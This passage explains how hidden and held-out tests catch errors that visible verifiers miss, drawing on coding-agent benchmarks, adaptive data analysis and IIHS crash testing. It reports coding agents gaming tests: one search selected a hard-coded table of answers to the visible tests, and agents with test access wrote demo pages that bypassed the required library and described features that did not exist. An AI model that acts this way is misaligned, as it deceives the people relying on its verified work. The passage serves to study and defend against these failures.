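
Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 passing brackets are accepted errors, and that sound brackets always pass the hidden test. All 1,000 pass the visible tests, so the held-out gap among them is *s* × *h*.

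Operators might hide twelve more single loads, similar in size and direction to the twelve listed ones. The thin rib described earlier reaches 65 percent of its yield stress under load case 7, so a hidden load of the same kind would have to be 54 percent larger to make it yield. Load cases 3 and 7 together take the rib to 125 percent, and it would yield even if both loads were 15 percent smaller. If the single loads expose 2 of the 50 errors and a set of combined loads exposes 40, the results are:

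| Hidden test | *h* | Held-out gap | Accepted errors among brackets that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve more single loads | 4% | 0.2 points | 4.8% |
| Combined loads | 80% | 4 points | 1.0% |

The single loads add little because the visible tests have already removed most brackets that would fail under one load. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret, since either *s* or *h* may be low. A large gap is more informative because, if sound brackets always pass, *s* must be at least as large as the gap.

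Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general rule. Let θA be the probability that check A misses a given fault, and θB the same for check B. If the two checks work separately on each fault, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

mean(θA) × mean(θB) + covariance(θA, θB)

When B is a repeat of A, the covariance is the variance of θA, which is never negative. Suppose a check has a 10 percent chance of missing a fault from one half of the fault types and a 90 percent chance of missing one from the other half. It misses 50 percent of faults on average. Running it twice misses 41 percent, compared with 25 percent if the misses were independent. Replacing the second run with a check that has the opposite strengths would cut this to 9 percent.

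Littlewood and colleagues applied the rule to an experiment with two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. To find the faults, 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests. In the second program, one fault escaped 94 percent of the testers but only 15 percent of the readers. From such rates, they calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3 percent of its faults, two rounds of testing 32.9 percent, and one round of each 17.9 percent. One round of each was also best for the first program, although the two methods' weaknesses overlapped slightly there.

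### Hidden tests that combine features

SpecBench, the programming benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, resembles the combined-load example because its hidden tests combine features. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference program) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each reference program passes every visible and hidden test, so the hidden tests can be passed.

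The coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. For one agent, Claude Code, the average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

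Zhao and colleagues attribute this growth to interactions, which multiply faster than features. For example, 12 load cases form 66 pairs, while 24 form 276. Thinner visible testing may also contribute. The longest tasks had about nine times as much code as the shortest on average, but almost the same number of visible tests (54 against 53). However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

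Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the largest gaps often grew. In one search for a C compiler, an agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search later selected a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of them and none of the hidden tests.

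An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues used a hidden test closer to engineering practice. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible test timed each program alone, and the hidden test timed it inside a complete training job. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

### Lack of skill or exploitation

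Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, because the hidden tests add no new requirements. But weaker models had larger gaps than stronger models with nearly the same visible scores, which suggests that part of the gap comes from lack of skill. A weak model may be able to write each type of database query but not make them work together.

The programs support this reading. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features worked separately but did not share information. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, warns that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor instead checked for answers that were copied from the visible tests or hard-coded.

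Zhao and colleagues also added combination tests to the visible set. This should have reduced the gap if agents could write programs that combined features and lacked only the feedback to do so. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database, but it rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The last two results suggest that the agents lacked the skill to combine the features.

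A gap can also appear without optimization against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler under human supervision, using the test suite of GCC, an established compiler. That suite tested only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler passed 97.8 percent of their visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that gives three inputs to a function that takes two.

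The choice of hidden tests affects the size of this gap. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the GCC suite, which the compiler passes in full. Without them, it would have passed about 99 of 149, or 66 percent, and the gap would have been about 31 points instead of 14.5.

A compliance engineer may not care whether a gap comes from exploitation or lack of skill, because a bracket that breaks under combined loads is unsafe either way. The cause matters more when deciding how to fix the problem. Adding combined loads to the verifier can help if the generator is able to design for them. If it isn't, it needs better training or an easier brief, and until then operators have to reject its faulty designs.

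### A random share of the same tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found less benefit from hidden tests in *EVILGENIE*. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they hid a random 30 percent of the tests, up to ten. They also had language models judge whether each final program was a genuine attempt.

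Hidden tests added little to what the judges found. On problems with clear requirements, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. Three faulty programs by Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests because they used shortcuts that happened to suit the available tests. For example, a program might solve small inputs properly and print 0 for every large one. If 0 is the right answer for nearly all the large inputs in the pool, the program will usually pass the hidden tests too. Splitting the pool at random is better at catching memorized answers, which rarely fit new inputs.

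Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, Gabor and colleagues classified 7 as reward hacks, 3 as shortcuts and 4 as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. They counted those four as false alarms because they were looking for misconduct. A compliance engineer, who wants to find every faulty design, would count them as accepted errors.

Five of the 14 came from problems whose tests were faulty or too strict. On the remaining problems, the hidden tests caught 9 of the 12 known accepted errors, which puts *h* at 75 percent. The true figure may be lower, because Gabor and colleagues did not manually review most programs that passed every test and raised no other warning.

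These results are compatible with SpecBench's because the two benchmarks used different kinds of hidden tests. In *EVILGENIE*, the hidden tests resembled the visible ones, and only about 3 percent of the programs that passed the visible tests on clear problems failed a hidden one. SpecBench's hidden tests covered interactions that its visible tests left out. Its programs were also much larger, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference. Program size also affects language-model judges. They can read a whole contest solution, but Gabor and colleagues cite worse results for them on larger software projects.

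### Tests an agent can run but not read

Hiding a test's content is not enough if the generator still receives the results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive web table in a different programming framework. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They were asked to build a library of parts that other programmers could reuse, with the original table as the specification.

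Ma and colleagues used 222 tests of the table's behavior. Because a library does nothing visible on its own, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to call it. Some agents had no access to the tests, while others could run them repeatedly and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of the runs with access included a warning to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal.

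Ma and colleagues also inspected four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In the table, a library is "bypassed" if at least one of these parts was missing or unused because the demonstration page did the work itself.

| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: library bypassed | GPT: tests passed | GPT: library bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
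| None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 runs | 148–173 | 0 of 3 runs |
| With the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a working library. Another GPT run passed 221 tests without producing a library. To confirm the inspection, Ma and colleagues disabled 12 library parts that appeared unused, and no test result changed. When they disabled the resizing code in a library that the page did use, 12 of 29 resizing tests failed.

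A similar failure could occur with brackets if the generator also designed the test rig. A bracket might then pass because the rig carried the load.

The 222 tests worked as held-out tests only when the agents had no access to them. In each of those runs, the tests exposed between 33 and 74 missing behaviors. Agents with access could revise their work until nearly every test passed, and one run used the tests 114 times, so the tests had become part of the verifier. The library inspection still caught errors because it examined something the tests could not detect.

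Ma and colleagues consider both exploitation and lack of skill as explanations. One agent proposed in its notes to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it deliberately wrote for the tests. But in several final messages, agents described library features that did not exist or that the page did not use, so they may not have recognized the problem. The study covers only one task, with three runs for each agent and condition, so it cannot show how common this failure is.

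### Blind spots that both checks share

A hidden test cannot expose a fault that its own method leaves out. If the hidden loads run on the verifier's simulator, the test repeats the simulator's mistakes about welds, as would an audit that used the same weld model. For those faults *h* is zero, however many load combinations the operators hide. A test that uses the same surrogate as the verifier also repeats the surrogate's errors. Two checks based on the same edition of a design code share its omissions, even if separate teams write the checks.

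Tests can also inherit misunderstandings from the design. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs and then write tests for the faulty ones. Tests written after the faulty program in the same conversation caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so both figures may be lower than for ordinary errors.

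Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it reviewed its tests with the faulty program in view, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Differences in how much of the code the tests ran did not explain the results. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that tests written after the program often treated its wrong output as correct, although they did not measure this directly. Writing tests from the description avoids copying the program's mistakes, but if the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the description both times.

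Using a separate organization does not guarantee an independent check. In 2018, a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed during construction, killing six people. The US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, identified the probable cause as errors by the designer, FIGG, in calculating the load and capacity of a joint. Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design inadequately and missed the errors.

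State rules had prevented FIGG from giving the review to another of its offices, according to ENR, a construction magazine. But the outside reviewer did not evaluate the stages of construction or the joints connecting the truss to the deck and canopy, including the joint that failed. FIGG had negotiated the reviewer's fee down from $110,000 to $61,000, and the time for the review fell from ten weeks to seven. Construction Dive, a trade publication, reports that the load on the failed joint was almost double FIGG's figure.

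Adding more AI judges also helps less when they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If every pair of *n* judges has the same error correlation ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this is about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

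Choosing better or more varied models may not remove these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Hossain and colleagues observed strong correlations even between accurate judges from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different class of judging model and found that their errors were correlated too, though it tested only two models of the second class.

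A second check is more useful if it relies on different assumptions from the first and examines different properties. For a simulated bracket, a physical test can expose a weak weld that the simulator treats as perfect. Engineers can also write hidden tests from the original requirement, before they see the generator's designs or the verifier's code. They still need to confirm that the second check covers the faults they are worried about.

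Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Operators can do this for a held-out test by running it on accepted errors that random audits have found. If 20 of 50 errors fail the held-out test, *h* is about 40 percent, and a gap of 2 points among passing brackets implies that *s* is about 5 percent. Operators must exclude errors they first found with the held-out test, because all of them fail it and would inflate the estimate of *h*.

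## How secret tests lose their value, and when to replace them

Operators can end up tuning a generator to their tests even if they hide every test from it. Suppose they train 20 versions of the bracket generator, run each on 100 hidden load combinations, and keep the version that passes the most. Assume every version would pass 90 percent in the long run and that the versions' failures are unrelated. The best of the 20 will pass about 95 of the 100 on average, because it happens to suit those tests, but it would pass only about 90 of 100 new combinations.

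The operators passed information about the hidden tests to the generator by choosing which version to keep, even though the generator never received a hidden load or result. If they train 20 variants of the winner and choose among them with the same tests, they pass on more information, and the hidden tests gradually become part of the compliance verifier.

### How much a few answers reveal

*Adaptive data analysis* studies what happens when the results of one analysis influence the next analysis of the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a reused test set can become. The experiment used 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could predict more than half of the labels. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated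 with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50 percent. The analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm each attribute, which would normally seem like a precaution.

The damage depends on how many different sequences of answers the operators could have received. If a version is chosen without any reference to 2,000 randomly drawn hidden tests, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it scores at least 5 percentage points above its true pass rate to 0.0045 percent. If the operators instead reached their current version after ten yes-or-no answers from the hidden tests, there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one version. The chance that the version they reached is overrated by at least 5 points is therefore at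 most 1,024 times that limit, or about 4.6 percent.

If each answer were instead a score rounded to a whole percentage, there would be about 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the calculation would give no guarantee. Overly detailed scores can use up a hidden set within a few queries.

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed *Thresholdout*, an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the hidden set. It compares a version's scores on the visible and hidden sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the visible score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Random noise in the threshold also limits how much any single hidden test can influence the answers.

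The required number of hidden tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many tests. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires.

Thresholdout works well only if the visible and hidden tests sample the same kind of case. The twelve single load cases and a hidden set of combinations measure different things, so their results might differ by more than the threshold in most comparisons, which would quickly exhaust the budget. Operators would need a second, visible sample of combinations to compare with the hidden one.

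*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where public leaderboards rank entrants on hidden data. The method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 90, a version scoring 90.6 still shows as 90, while one scoring 91.4 shows as 91. This hides small changes that come from luck, so the entrant can't use them to guide later versions.

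They compared it with an ordinary leaderboard under a deliberate attack. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer should score about 61 percent, even though it would do no better than chance on any other data.

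On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from such an attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden labels. The Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000 labels, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten and the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.1. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than one proportional to √(log *k*/*n*). When they applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed, so honest entrants lost little.

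The protection weakens if one entrant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Design teams that share their results would pose the same problem.

For a design team, these results suggest reporting only whether a new version clearly beats the current one, without the margin or the names of the failed tests. The team should also decide in advance how many results to report from a hidden set, and replace the set once it reaches that limit. A separate final set should remain unused until the team has stopped making changes. If a version fails the final set and engineers repair the version, they need another final set, because the first has influenced the design.

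A hidden set can also be too small to help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system of self-improving agents in which the test process releases only the hidden pass rate. In its largest test suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this as evidence of real improvement, but the hidden gain amounts to only two cases. Most of its other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, which the paper accepts can reveal little except gross failures.

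### Why public leaderboards held up

These worst cases seldom appeared in the public benchmarks of the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set. The order of the models hardly changed, and the best models generally lost less, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop. The top CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6 to 73.1.

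Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they had copied the original selection process as closely as they could. A lower score on a replacement hidden test may therefore mean only that the new test is harder. Operators can check by running several generators on both tests, including an old generator that they never tuned on either. If all the generators lose about the same amount, the new test is probably harder. If the most heavily tuned generator loses much more than the others, overfitting is more likely.

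Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores from 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle ranks entrants on one part of the hidden data during a competition and uses another part once, at the end, to choose the winner. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Competitions with more overfitting usually had very small test sets or had not divided the data at random. Blum and Hardt had suggested that one reason for such results is that an analyst who uses hidden data only to check whether a new version is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

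More recent studies have tested AI agents, which can make many more attempts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. They found little overfitting when the agents received only scores. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well or slightly better. With 50 queries, 7 improvements and 5,000 hidden examples, the general bound guarantees that the last score is within 4.7 points of the true value.

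Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the successful strategies. They summarized each strategy in 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the hidden data. The new agent matched the original in 38 of 41 cases. When they let agents read the hidden examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10 percent better on those examples than on new ones. Summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed for 6 of the other 64. Engineers could use the same procedure to detect overfitting. However, a detailed bracket can contain far more information than a short recipe for training a model, so the reassuring result may not apply to a search that adjusts a bracket's dimensions directly against hidden results.

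*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual decisions in such a process. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and a selection rule decided whether to adopt one. When the rule adopted whichever change scored best on a reused set of 2,000 examples, about 19 percent of the adopted changes did not improve the score on a separate set. The final program was still 7.04 points better than the first, and the reused set overstated this improvement by only 0.43 points. The final score can therefore be reliable even when many of the adopted changes are useless. In a design generator, each useless change could also alter how designs behave in the unchecked region.

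Their remedy, REUSE, reveals only which change it adopted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. With an overall error limit of 5 percent, each candidate in the first round has an error allowance of about 0.16 percent. By round 100, after three adopted changes, the allowance is about 4 in 10¹⁶. With 2,000 examples, REUSE adopted no false improvements in 60 runs and gained 7.02 points on average. Dividing the 5 percent limit equally among all possible comparisons also prevented false improvements but gained only 2.35 points, probably because early changes had to meet a much stricter standard. With 10,000 examples, equal division gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19.

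### Crash tests on the other side of the car

All these methods protect a hidden set from overuse, but they do not add tests that it lacks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization that rates cars, found such an omission in its own programme. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating.

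IIHS later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good driver-side ratings. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor, so the held-out gap in good ratings was about 86 percentage points. In the worst case, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger compartment than it had on the driver's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies such intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings.

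Designing for the test doesn't explain every difference, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can strengthen the driver's side of any car. But the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visible reinforcement on that side only, and two other models that looked symmetrical also did much worse on the passenger's side. The manufacturers weren't necessarily acting in bad faith, since IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if this let them strengthen more vehicles quickly.

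Results from an older test support the view that the choice of test shaped the cars. The RAV4 and a Honda CR-V both did well when IIHS ran its moderate overlap test, which covers 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the research, explained that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run this test on the other side. No other organization ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to make both sides equally strong.

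IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 top award. IIHS (2017) reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating and that none had a marginal or poor structure. The earlier research had given manufacturers some warning. Mueller said some had evidently paid attention to it, because many of the new cars had airbags that seemed designed for the test (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017).

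The improvement was uneven. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* describes a later round in which five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings. But AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS puts eight midsize SUVs to passenger side test* (2018) reports that IIHS found serious deficiencies in some of the eight midsize SUVs it tested that year. These groups contained different types of car, so the change in ratings does not precisely measure the new test's effect.

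The passenger-side test worked as a held-out test only once. After IIHS published the results and began rating that side, it became another visible test. This made it more useful for improving cars but less useful for learning what manufacturers neglect when nobody is checking.

### Turning failures into new tests

Software tests can also stay secret for years and still miss faults. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that had passed the hidden tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. Five coding agents wrote new tests from each problem's description and one correct solution, without seeing the official tests or the programs being checked. These tests exposed faults in at least 906 of the programs, or 4.4 percent. The official tests were still the better single check. One agent's tests missed 1,136 of the programs that AtCoder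 had rejected.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes new tests after examining programs that have already passed a coding benchmark. An AI agent compares each program with the written task and writes a test for any requirement that the program seems to violate. The program must fail this test, and the benchmark's reference solution must pass it. A second agent then confirms that the task requires the tested behavior. One program, which had to produce a smaller compressed file, cut off the end of the file and left it unreadable. It had passed the official test because that test checked only the file's length.

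The audits refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs, which puts *s* at 34.4 percent. The rate ranged from 7.6 percent on one benchmark to 53.6 percent on another, and it depends on the judgment of AI auditors. The two highest rates came from benchmarks with new tests written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of older ones.

Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method on three of the benchmarks. They first added tests for requirements that the official tests obviously missed, then audited up to three randomly chosen programs per task. When a test exposed a fault, they ran it on all the other programs for that task. This recovered 72.4 percent of the refutations at 15.4 percent of the cost. Without the random audits, the added tests recovered 13.4 percent. An earlier system that writes all its extra tests before seeing any program recovered 9.9 percent. Most of the useful tests therefore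 came from examining actual failures that test writers had not foreseen.

The shared tests also rejected many programs that the individual audits had not refuted. Only about 49 percent of the 1,863 rejections matched the individual audits. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A shared test may enforce one reading of an unclear requirement, and it is applied to every program without a new check of whether that program follows another reasonable reading. Operators should therefore treat a failed shared test as a reason to review the design, not as proof of a violation.

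*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as generators improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers. In a discussion of the paper, one of its defenders added that each exploit reveals a part of the user's intention that nobody had written down. The IIHS and TestJack results support this where a test leaves out part of the requirement. They do not show that every fixed test soon becomes useless, and the image benchmarks remained informative for years. How quickly a test needs replacing depends on what it omits, how strongly its results influence the design, and how capable the generator is.

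### Rotating, redrawing and retiring tests

Operators can replace hidden tests by rotating through a fixed pool, drawing new tests at random each time, or retiring each test once they publish it.

Rotating secret test sets delays the leak of information about them. Suppose operators have five independent sets of 2,000 tests, use a different one each month, and take ten yes-or-no answers from each. The earlier calculation applies to each set only in its first month, because when the first set returns in the sixth month, the operators have already used it to choose among versions of the generator. Adding new sets would be better than repeating the cycle. A fixed pool is also unfair to newcomers, whose designs compete with others that have had longer to adapt to it. If one set is harder than the rest, a sound design may score worse because of the month it arrives.

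Drawing new tests each time avoids this accumulation. Dwork and colleagues describe fresh data as the only safe approach known before their work. New tests suit requirements that cover a range of conditions, because a computer can draw thousands of load combinations and temperatures from that range. But they still can't reveal failures that occur outside the range or that the simulator doesn't model correctly.

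Chance affects designers more under this policy. A bracket that fails 1 percent of permitted combinations has about a 61 percent chance of passing 50 random ones. Two such identical brackets, tested on separate draws, would get different verdicts 48 percent of the time. Operators can reduce this effect by using larger samples and by comparing rival designs on the same draw. Allowing retries to make up for bad luck also helps bad designs. A bracket that fails 5 percent of combinations passes a 50-case test only 8 percent of the time, but has a 55 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

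The third policy is to publish a hidden test after use, move it into the compliance verifier, and write another to replace it. Designers can then see exactly why they failed, and every later design has to pass that test. This policy suits physical tests and tests written by experts, which are too expensive to create anew for each design. The main drawback for operators is that they must keep writing new tests, which Recht and colleagues found hard to match in difficulty to the old ones. Honest designers face requirements that seem to keep changing, and may have to rework a product that passed the year before. IIHS reduced this problem by publishing its research in 2016, starting the ratings in 2017, and making them a condition of its top award for 2018.

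Fresh tests can also help operators decide when to retire an old set. If the current generator passes 95 percent of the old hidden tests, they can run it on 600 new ones drawn in the same way. A 90 percent pass rate on the new tests would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so sampling error in them would be unlikely to explain the drop. Operators should also replace a hidden set if its contents appear in training data, or if audits of accepted designs keep finding faulty ones that pass it. A test that every design passes may still be worth keeping in the verifier, but it no longer helps operators choose between designs. IIHS's moderate overlap test had reached this point by 2016, when no vehicle had earned less than a good rating for more than four years.

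### Public requirements, secret instances

Honest designers can object to all secret testing because they cannot meet a requirement they do not know about. A supplier who had only the twelve load cases could fairly complain about failing a combination the contract never mentioned. Secret tests can also be wrong without anyone outside noticing. When Xie and colleagues checked the tests their agents had written, they had to drop 1,094 apparent failures because every input that caused them broke the rules of the problem.

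The usual reply is to publish the requirement and keep only the test instances secret. A brief could state that a bracket must not yield under any two of the twelve loads acting together, at any temperature between −30 and 80°C. The designer knows everything needed to make a sound bracket, and the operators hide only which pairs and temperatures they will test. Lazear's long list of possible exam questions works similarly. Human designers can use the published requirement even if a trained generator does not, and operators have a fair basis for rejecting designs that fail.

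The wording of a published requirement may be unclear, so it does not settle every dispute. TestJack handles some of these cases by recording a fault in the task description instead of refuting the program. Operators can do the same, and can run each hidden test on a known sound design before using it to reject others. Designers who fail may also ask to see the test, and refusing is hard if the failure loses them a contract. Once shown, that instance can no longer serve as a secret test, so operators who promise every rejected designer an explanation need at least as many new tests as the disputes they expect.
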